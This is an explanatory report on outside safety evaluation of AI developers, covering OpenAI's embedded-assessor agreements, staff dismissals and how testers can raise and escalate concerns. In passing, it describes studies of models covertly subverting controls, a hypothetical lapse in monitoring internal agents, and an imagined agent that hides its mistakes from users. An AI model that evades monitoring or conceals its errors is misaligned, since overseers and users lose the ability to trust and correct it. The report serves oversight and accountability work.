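In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to thezvi, they had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report. Korbak was OpenAI's technical point of contact for the outside evaluators.

Korbak, whose job was to communicate with METR, says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he had done so. OpenAI says an investigation found mishandling of sensitive information and a breach of trust, and that the conduct went beyond what the three described in their letter about the dismissals.

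Both sides accept that OpenAI dismissed the three employees and that their handling of information was at issue. They disagree about what the employees shared, whether they had permission, and whether the conduct justified dismissal. Korbak may have been doing his job in general and still have shared something he should not have. OpenAI may also have applied a vague rule more strictly to employees who were pressing for openness.

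The public evidence consists mostly of statements from the people involved. To decide between their accounts, an outsider would need to see the messages the employees sent, the rules that applied at the time, and how OpenAI had treated similar conduct by others. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish confidential messages, but it can't expect outsiders to treat its finding as established if nobody else can examine the evidence.

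Information that has emerged since October is more about the access negotiations than the alleged mishandling. Balesni wrote in November that in the week he left, he had watched outside auditors bargain with OpenAI for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", given that Altman had already made a public promise. By his account, nobody had a good answer. This supports the claim that employees disagreed with the company about access, but it does not show that the disagreement caused the dismissals. Balesni also has an obvious interest in how people see the dismissals.

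### Why losing an inside contact matters to outsiders

OpenAI did not ban METR, and it signed another agreement with METR in November. But evaluators can still lose a lot when a developer dismisses the employee they work with, because outsiders often don't know which records exist and need someone to tell them what to ask for. During the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI researchers explained how the company had assembled its data. One of them also helped the investigators examine 18.8 million entries that were not in the investigators' own dataset.

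A new contact can learn the filing system but may not know about unwritten agreements. Suppose an evaluator's contact has agreed by telephone that a certain failure rate isn't confidential. When the evaluator sends in her draft two months later, the contact has gone and his replacement marks the figure for removal. She has no record of the call, and the one person who could confirm the agreement no longer speaks for the company.

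The remaining staff may also become more careful. An employee who believes that Korbak lost his job for talking to METR will probably copy in a lawyer before answering METR's next question, or leave it unanswered. That may happen even if OpenAI's account is correct, because colleagues can't see exactly what Korbak did wrong. The evaluator also has a reason to hold back, since pressing for an answer could harm the person who gives it. The three former employees may have legal remedies, but those wouldn't restore METR's contact.

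### The terms for four embedded assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four research organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce evaluates AI models for safety risks, and Goodfire makes tools for analysing a model's internal workings. OpenAI said assessors would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and model checkpoints (copies saved during training). Each assessor's access depends on its project.

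| Assessor | Subject | Extent | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase; a second project on monitoring awaits agreement | Findings, subject to redaction |
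| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended for early 2027 | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Researchers embedded to monitor and debug training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

METR can choose its own priorities and experiments within the training run. It had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, and OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the project was narrower than that. According to Mother Jones, in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the outside teams.

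Apollo Research has published the most detailed terms, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It says it will examine whether training rewards models for subverting controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will see relevant code, data and training results, and can question models at intermediate stages of training. Its access covers only agreed claims, models and periods (UA.News, *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*).

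OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property, but it has promised not to withhold material merely because it is unfavourable. The same promise applies to redactions, so OpenAI may remove confidential evidence from a report but may not delete a finding just because it looks bad. The promise improves on the contract excerpts from 2025, which required OpenAI's approval without limiting its grounds for refusal. It will still be hard to enforce, because the most damaging evidence may also be the most confidential.

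OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else at the company approaches the assessors, they have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Transluce, too, can speak only to researchers OpenAI has approved.

Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless it establishes the facts independently or OpenAI formally confirms them in an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo may also describe how redactions affect what readers can judge. It calls these "meta-transparency" rights and regards them as essential to the project.

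### When an employee reveals an unreported failure

In an invented case under Apollo's terms, an OpenAI engineer wants to tell an assessor that the software monitoring internal agents stopped working for four days in October, and that his team never reported it. The outage is relevant to one of the claims Apollo is testing, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. If nobody was monitoring the models for those four days, OpenAI can't know what they did.

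The assessor and the engineer can talk directly if OpenAI has approved the engineer as a contact. Otherwise, the assessor must bring in the company before discussing the matter in any detail. The engineer may then decide to say nothing, particularly if he remembers what happened to Korbak, and the assessor would know only that someone had wanted to talk.

If they do talk, the assessor still can't publish the engineer's account, but she can look for her own evidence. If Apollo has the monitoring records for October, she may find four days with no entries and confirm that agents were running throughout. Apollo would then have established the failure independently and could report it. OpenAI might ask it to remove the records or the name of the system. Apollo would have to leave out confidential details, but could tell readers that it had seen evidence it could not share.

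However, Apollo may not be able to get the records if October falls outside the agreed period or the agents ran on a model that the agreement does not cover. Apollo would then ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI confirmed the failure, Apollo could publish it with that confirmation. OpenAI might add that a backup system had been running, which the engineer did not know. The best argument for requiring attestation is that employees can be wrong about events outside their own team, and an assessor who published every casual remark without checking it would soon publish something false.

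If OpenAI declined, Apollo could write something like this: "We could not establish whether monitoring was continuous in October. OpenAI declined to attest to information relevant to this question." A careful reader would suspect a problem but would not learn that an employee had described a four-day failure. Apollo could also refuse to endorse the claim about internal use. It could not publish the engineer's account, even if OpenAI denied it and the assessor believed him.

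The assessor can also privately urge OpenAI to repair the monitoring, which may be the quickest way to make the system safer. But requesting either a repair or an attestation could expose the engineer if only three people knew about the failure, so she should first ask him whether he accepts that risk. The whistleblower laws where they work determine whether either of them could lawfully take the matter to a regulator.

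### The critics' objections and OpenAI's replies

Much of the criticism concerned the assessors' access to employees. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale, who had pointed out that the assessors could not read OpenAI's internal Slack, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. She argued that employees "help you find your blind spots". Assessors who depend on documents cannot examine problems that nobody wrote down.

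OpenAI answered that assessors could ask to speak to people not on the approved list and had a process for obtaining statements about things they learned informally. These options make the restrictions less rigid, but OpenAI still controls both. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet and that OpenAI expected to "deepen these relationships over time". Lama Ahmad, who co-wrote OpenAI's white paper on red teaming, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

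Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI's announcement, quoted by ITPro, linked the programme to a different commitment, the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the company had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Thezvi thought the new terms plausibly satisfied the accord, but noted that OpenAI had not mentioned Altman's pledge and that the access was "nothing like employee level".

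Mowshowitz also objected that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR, for instance, may discover that a model misbehaved in training, but nobody is assigned to find out whether managers had promised to stop training if that happened. This may be the hardest criticism to meet with gradual improvements, because OpenAI could add Slack and a hundred more approved employees without assigning any assessor to check its compliance.

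Goodfire's findings deserve less weight than a critical audit when their main audience is OpenAI's own research staff. Mowshowitz thought the company's project resembled contract work for OpenAI. He also wrote, citing The Information, that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. The company evidently values its independence, and its tools may well make models safer.

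Some restrictions have a sound basis. An assessor who moves from one developer to the next could carry valuable secrets to a competitor, even unintentionally, and companies have said they worry about this. Internal messages also contain personal matters and security details unrelated to AI safety. But OpenAI could deal with part of this problem by controlling devices and where people work, as it did in the summer, without choosing every person an assessor may question.

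Several critics welcomed the programme despite their objections. Nathan Calvin, whose comments Zvi Mowshowitz quoted, called METR's assignment extremely narrow but considered the four projects reasonable collaborations. Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them. They mainly objected that OpenAI might present a useful pilot as fulfilling a much larger promise.

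### Anthropic's assessors and Apollo's complaint

In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers employee-level access to study its safety practices and risks, in addition to its September arrangement with Accenture. The term "employee-level" suggests far more freedom than OpenAI's list of approved contacts, but it doesn't specify what METR may publish. An assessor with this access might still have to leave the most important documents out of a report.

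Security specialists disagreed about how much six people could achieve. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security hoped the practice would become standard. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs also supported it, but said six people could not audit a leading AI company. Anthropic had compared its assessors to bank examiners, but Krell said large banks have whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience to draw on. He expected METR's researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

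Krell's objection applies to OpenAI as well, where Apollo also has six people. A narrow assignment can help a team of that size study one question thoroughly instead of sampling fifty. But the assignment has to be wide enough to answer the question, and by early December Apollo no longer thought its assignment was wide enough.

Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that researchers at Nightingale said the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

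The November announcements partly support Apollo's complaint. They describe a project covering training, testing and internal use, and OpenAI said that even the first stage would include "selected public and unreleased models". If Meinke has described the new position accurately, the project is now much smaller. But the terms always confined Apollo to agreed models and claims. Without seeing the agreement, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reduced the scope or the two sides had understood it differently from the start.

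The reports in early December said that Apollo had complained, not that it had withdrawn. Labenz had lost his place on OpenAI's red team in 2022 because he called people outside the company. Apollo, by contrast, had secured the right to discuss the limits of its work before the work began. It used that right within three weeks of the announcement, while OpenAI still had time to widen Apollo's access before the four months end.

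## December 2026: The risks of speaking out, and how a contributor can decide and proceed

Apollo could complain publicly about OpenAI because its agreement let it describe the limits of its work. Few testers have such a clause. Those without one have to weigh taking a concern past their contact at the developer against what the company might do in return. There is much more evidence for some of the consequences they fear than for others.

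### What has happened to testers, and what they only fear

The table ranks seven consequences by how well public evidence documents them for external testers, with the best documented first.

| Consequence | What has happened | What remains a fear |
|---|---|---|
| Account suspension | Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen; OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection also suspended accounts during public-interest research | A permanent ban for an embarrassing finding |
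| Removal from a programme | OpenAI removed Labenz from its red team in 2022, by his account, and apparently blocked all early Sora users in 2024 | Removal for a report made only to the developer |
| Damage to reputation | OpenAI staff called Labenz "guilty of indiscretions", as he recalls a board member telling him | A blacklist that developers share |
| Loss of future access or contracts | METR says its need for good relations with developers has influenced how it reports | A developer dropping an evaluator over a report |
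| Subpoenas | OpenAI served them on nonprofit critics in 2025, but those critics were not testers | A demand for a tester's notes and messages |
| Contract or trade-secret claims | Cisco and Internet Security Systems sued Michael Lynn in 2005 over conventional software | A similar lawsuit over an AI model |
| Prosecution | The FBI made inquiries about Lynn, but prosecutors never charged him | Charges under anti-hacking law for a jailbreak |

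A suspended tester may have broken the terms of service, or an automatic filter may have closed the account before anyone at the company read the findings, so a suspension isn't always retaliation. Labenz's removal was more clearly a response to what he had said. Loss of future access is the hardest consequence to prove, because a developer doesn't have to explain why it chose someone else.

Companies can also put pressure on a critic's employer. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* quotes Steven Adler, who wrote that several think-tank sources had described this pattern at the chipmaker Nvidia: if the company disliked the implications of someone's work, "your bosses might hear about it". These accounts are anonymous and come from policy researchers, but an evaluator's employee could be in the same position, because the evaluator needs the developer's cooperation.

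Most of the known legal threats in AI were against people who were not testing models. Meta enforced an arbitration clause that stopped Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, from promoting her book criticizing the company. Transformer reported that an AI company sent a cease-and-desist letter to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders, over its campaign for developers to publish their whistleblowing policies. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, would not name the company. Testers may have received similar letters without disclosing them, so the shortage of public cases doesn't prove that developers don't threaten testers.

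### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics in 2025

A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or testify, and it can reach people who are not part of the lawsuit. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that in early August 2025, OpenAI served two subpoenas on Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy. One was for Encode and the other for Calvin himself.

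*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that a man with legal documents knocked on Tyler Johnston's door on the evening of 19 August. Johnston was the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, a watchdog that had published a 50-page report on OpenAI. By mid-October, at least seven nonprofits had received subpoenas, according to *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (NBC News, 2025).

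OpenAI said it needed the information for its legal battle with Elon Musk, who co-founded the company and now runs a competitor. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said that Encode had sided with Musk early on, and that OpenAI wanted to find out about conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He also said that OpenAI was not suing Encode or Calvin and that using a sheriff to deliver subpoenas was standard procedure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reported that OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary also described the effort as a way to expose conflicts of interest.

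The recipients objected that the demands were far too broad. For example, OpenAI asked The Midas Project for all its communications with journalists and lawmakers, which would reveal much more than who funded it. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the subpoenas "an attempt to bully nonprofit critics". Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that the subpoena to Encode "doesn't seem great". According to Transformer, OpenAI tried to find links to Musk but failed.

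The subpoenas harmed small organisations even though OpenAI had not sued them. Encode had three full-time employees, and Calvin called the episode "the most stressful period of my professional life" in a post that thezvi quoted in *OpenAI #15*. Johnston said insurers had refused to cover The Midas Project because of the news coverage, according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*. He suggested that making an organisation uninsurable could restrict its speech as effectively as intimidation.

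A company in a lawsuit may reasonably ask whether its opponent is paying its critics. But OpenAI could have found that out by requesting only funding records, so the breadth of its demands supports the critics' complaint. That breadth doesn't prove that OpenAI meant to intimidate them, since lawyers often ask for more than they expect to get.

The subpoenas went to advocacy groups, watchdogs and a charitable foundation, and the dispute was about OpenAI's corporate structure and AI policy. This doesn't show that OpenAI subpoenas people for reporting flaws. Still, a tester's findings could become evidence in someone else's lawsuit, such as California's case against OpenAI. A subpoena might then cover the tester's notes and messages asking friends for advice.

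### When speaking out is justified, and when it is a duty

Whistleblowers usually break a confidence, so people tend to think that their actions need justifying, according to Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*. Boot also asks whether anyone can have a duty to do something that may cost them their job or even put them in prison. The philosopher Richard De George, who wrote about employees of large companies, answered both questions with five conditions:

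1. The company's product or policy will do serious harm to the public.
2. The employee has reported the danger to her superior.
3. The superior has done nothing effective, and she has exhausted the company's other channels, up to the board if necessary.
4. She has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
5. She has good reason to believe that going public will bring about the necessary change, and that the chance of success is worth the risk to herself.

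She may go public if the first three conditions hold, and she has a duty to if all five do. The fifth condition limits how much she must sacrifice. Ethics Sage's *When should you blow the whistle* describes the underlying principle as an obligation to prevent serious harm to others when doing so requires little sacrifice from us.

Suppose a volunteer red teamer finds that an unreleased agent hides its mistakes from users. She reports the problem to her only contact, the closest thing she has to a superior, but the contact stops replying two weeks before the launch. She can document how the agent behaved, but she doesn't know which safeguards the released version will have, so she can't be sure it will cause serious harm.

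The third condition fits her badly. Read literally, it lets her go public after one unanswered email because she knows of no other channel, though others may exist. A fairer version would require her to try every address she can reasonably find and allow time for a reply. Her evidence would convince an observer that the agent hid its mistakes, but not that the developer ignored them. The likely effect of going public is also uncertain, because nobody outside the company can repeat her tests until the agent is on sale. By De George's standard, then, outsiders will sometimes be justified in going public but will seldom have a duty to.

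Michael Davis, another philosopher, thought that this approach misdescribed real whistleblowers. They often suffer greatly for speaking out, some reveal wrongdoing that causes no obvious harm, and many speak too late to prevent anything. In his view, as CIO Wiki summarises it, people blow the whistle mainly to avoid being complicit in wrongdoing. Defenders of the older account reply that Davis misread both the theory and the famous cases.

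Under Davis's theory, someone must speak out if she learned of a serious wrong through her work for an organisation she joined voluntarily, and her work will contribute to that wrong unless she reveals it. Her beliefs about the wrong and her part in it must be justified and true. She doesn't need to show that speaking out will succeed.

The volunteer may meet the complicity condition even though she isn't an employee. If the developer advertises that outside experts tested the agent, her work helps persuade customers to trust it. But she might be able to end her complicity without revealing anything, by asking the company to remove her name and stop citing her tests. She also can't tell whether the developer has fixed the flaw since her last session. If it has, there may be no wrong to reveal.

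More strangely, Davis's theory gives no such duty to an independent tester who finds the same flaw in the public product, however dangerous the flaw is. She doesn't work for the developer, so she isn't complicit. De George's emphasis on harm is more useful to a tester deciding whether to warn the public, while Davis's emphasis on complicity is more useful for deciding whether to let a developer keep using her name.

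### The case for staying silent

A tester may be wrong about what the developer is doing. Labenz, for example, later concluded that he had seen only a small part of OpenAI's work. If he had gone to a newspaper in October 2022, he might have accused the company of neglecting something its engineers were already working on.

Even an accurate warning can help attackers if it gives too much detail.

Public complaints may also make developers less willing to invite outside testers. If a complaint leads a developer to end its testing programme, the lost testing might do more harm than the warning did good.

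People inside the company who helped her may suffer too. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI suspected the three researchers it dismissed in October of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators. The company's security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and then to show their Signal chats, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The two sides still dispute whether the researchers broke any rules.

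These are good reasons to be careful about publishing, but much weaker reasons not to tell the developer or, in confidence, a regulator, since either can check the facts without informing criminals. Silence also has drawbacks. Labenz kept quiet for over a year about the fact that GPT-4 would run a scam, and it still would at the end of that time. Wiblin argues that public pressure on AI companies has achieved a lot for modest effort, partly because the companies fear losing staff who come to see them as the bad guys.

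### What to ask for before signing

A tester has the most room to negotiate before signing an agreement. Five additions would prevent many of the problems that Labenz and others ran into:

- A named escalation contact. The agreement should identify a senior person outside the product team who will consider a concern that the usual contact has not resolved. Labenz had to find a board member through a friend.
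- A reply deadline. The developer could promise to acknowledge a safety concern within two working days and give a reasoned decision within ten, or before the release if that comes sooner.
- A right to state disagreement. If the system card misdescribes a finding, the tester may say so publicly without revealing confidential details.
- An exception for regulators. Nothing in the agreement prevents the tester from reporting a concern to a public authority or a lawyer, and she doesn't need to ask or tell the developer first.
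- Notice of how the developer used the findings. Before release, it tells the tester which findings it accepted, which it rejected and why.

The deadline should depend on the release date because ordinary complaint procedures are too slow. OpenAI revised its internal whistleblowing policy in January 2026 and now promises to acknowledge reports within two business days and provide an update within 30 days, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). An evaluator brought in shortly before a release might not get that update until after the launch. The policy lists gaps in red teaming among reportable safety concerns but describes no way to appeal the outcome.

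Testers should also ask whether such a policy covers them. AIWI found that OpenAI's 2024 version included contractors. In *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), the Future of Life Institute asked developers which groups their policies protect from retaliation. An unpaid red teamer should get the developer's answer about her own coverage in writing, since "contractor" may not include her.

The exception for regulators matters most to evaluation organisations in the United States. Ganz and Koch write in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that California's legislators cut protections for these organisations from SB 53 at the last minute. An NDA can therefore bar an evaluator from taking a concern to a regulator, or even to the developer's own board, unless another law overrides the NDA.

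An individual red teamer is unlikely to get all five terms from a company with a standard contract. She might first ask for the escalation contact and the exception for regulators, which place very little burden on an honest developer. If the company refuses even those, she can decide whether to test for it at all. She should confirm any spoken promise by email the same day, so that she has a record if her contact leaves.

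### Who advises testers

Several organisations help people who are considering whether to report a danger at an AI company. AIWI, led by Karl Koch and Maximilian Nebl, mainly directs people to the right help. It also runs Third Opinion, a service that lets people anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. AIWI, then called OAISIS, launched the service in December 2024 to help AI professionals judge whether a development was concerning (OAISIS's *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024)).

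Conversations with AIWI itself are not legally privileged, so a court could order their disclosure. For that reason it asks people to leave the details of their concern out of their messages. AIWI's *Contact Hub* lists organisations that can go further, including these:

| Organisation | Where | Cost | Help offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psst | US and UK | Free | Privileged talks with a lawyer; an encrypted system that matches similar reports |
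| The Signals Network | US and international | Free | Help with the press, lawyers, safe housing and money |
| Whistleblower Aid | US, with partner lawyers abroad | Free, apart from a small share of any SEC reward | Legal representation |
| Government Accountability Project | US | Reduced or free | Legal representation |
| Protect | UK | Free | Confidential advice on UK whistleblowing law |
| Whistleblower-Netzwerk | Germany | Free | Legal advice and psychological support |

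The hub refers to "employees and insiders" and lists each organisation's topics and countries, so a volunteer or independent tester should ask an organisation whether it will take her case. LASST, a US organisation that the lawyer Tyler Whitmer founded in 2024, has clearer rules. Its legal defence fund accepts employees, contractors and people with "any other 'insider' relationship", according to AIWI's *LASST*. An invited red teamer would probably qualify, but someone with only an ordinary account might not.

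LASST's lawyers give free, privileged advice, and the fund can pay for representation before or after a disclosure. It also covers the cost of responding to a subpoena, whoever issues it. It doesn't cover living expenses or security, and it won't support anyone who obtained information illegally, for example by hacking.

Research on AI whistleblowers has concentrated on employees. Ganz and Koch reported that every respondent to an AIWI survey of staff at leading developers had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch did not say how many people responded, so the result may reflect only a handful. AIWI has also worked with Coventry University on a survey about barriers to speaking up, but only employees of six companies can take part.

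AIWI and the nonprofit Blueprint for Free Speech have also collected 22 whistleblowing cases from AI and large technology companies, 16 of them anonymous (AIWI's *Publications*). A tester can learn from them what others went through, but not how often speaking out leads to retaliation.

### A worked example, from first report to publication

Joan Pruitt, a fictional pharmacist in Buffalo, New York, is a paid consultant for a developer about to release a chatbot called Alder. Her NDA covers everything about Alder's unreleased versions. This example is general information, not legal advice, and a lawyer who has read a contributor's actual contract may recommend different steps.

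On 11 January 2027, Pruitt notices that when a parent gives a child's weight in pounds, Alder sometimes treats the number as kilograms and suggests more than twice the correct dose of a medicine. This happens in 36 of 150 test conversations. The next day she sends a written report with the version number, settings, failure rate and likely harm. She uses the developer's own reporting system, so she doesn't have to keep confidential screenshots at home, and she starts a log of whom she told and when.

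Her contact thanks her but says nothing more. On 19 January she asks whether the developer accepts the finding, whether it will repair Alder before launch, and who decides. She requests an answer by 26 January. On that day her contact writes that the team is "aware of the issue" and that Alder will launch on 9 February.

Pruitt calls a lawyer on 27 January, before taking the matter higher. AIWI recommends getting legal advice first for serious concerns, and cites research finding that over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involved people who had reported internally. That figure may partly reflect how many whistleblowers start internally, but it shows that reporting internally can be risky. The lawyer confirms that New York's whistleblower law covers paid consultants and tells Pruitt she should normally notify the developer before going to an authority.

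On 29 January she writes to the developer's head of safety, attaches her first report and asks for a reply by 3 February. He replies on time that Alder will launch as planned, with a notice advising parents to check doses with a pharmacist. Pruitt doubts that a tired parent will read the notice at two in the morning, though she has no data to support this.

She and her lawyer send the state attorney general a confidential report on 4 February, with the January results and the developer's replies. The lawyer also points out that the company advertises Alder's doses as "pharmacist-checked", so selling Alder with a known dosing error may be deceptive. That gives her a suspected violation of law to report, which the federal trade-secret immunity requires. The attorney general's office confirms that it has the report but doesn't say what it will do.

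Alder launches on 9 February. Once the lawyer has checked that the NDA allows it, Pruitt opens an ordinary account and runs 150 new conversations. The error appears in 12 of them. On 11 February she sends these results to the developer and the attorney general, and tells the developer that she will publish them on 16 February.

A 45-day or 90-day wait would make little sense here, because criminals gain nothing from learning about the error and parents can protect themselves as soon as they hear of it. The five days give the developer a chance to repair Alder or point out a mistake in her tests.

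The developer doesn't reply, so Pruitt publishes a short statement. She reports that on 10 February the public version of Alder misread a child's weight in 12 of 150 conversations, and she advises parents to get doses from a pharmacist. With the developer's written permission, which her lawyer obtained earlier, she discloses that she has worked for the company. She leaves out the January failure rate, the company's emails and her report to the attorney general, so only the attorney general learns that the developer knew about the error before launch.

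### How the path changes for other testers

An unpaid red teamer in Pruitt's place would have no protection under New York's whistleblower law. She should therefore speak to a lawyer before she presses for a decision on 19 January.

An evaluator's employee would take the first report to her own manager, and her organisation would write to the developer. The organisation signed the agreement, so she could break its terms by contacting the head of safety on her own. If her managers hold the report back because they fear losing access to the next model, she needs her own lawyer, since the organisation's lawyer represents the organisation.

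In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, Ganz and Koch (2026) call for new laws to protect people who raise concerns as part of their normal duties, because an employer might otherwise argue that a red teamer who reported a danger was only doing her job. Until such laws exist, she may achieve more by persuading her organisation to act. The organisation can ask the developer for a decision, refuse to endorse the safety report and, if the contract allows, publish a test of the released version.

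An independent tester would not find the error until after 9 February, but she would not be bound by an NDA. She could report it to the developer on the day she found it and set a publication date in the same email. She could also publish her exact questions, which are harmless, so that others could repeat the test. Her main risk is losing her account, which could lock her out of her conversations, so she should save them before she sends the report.
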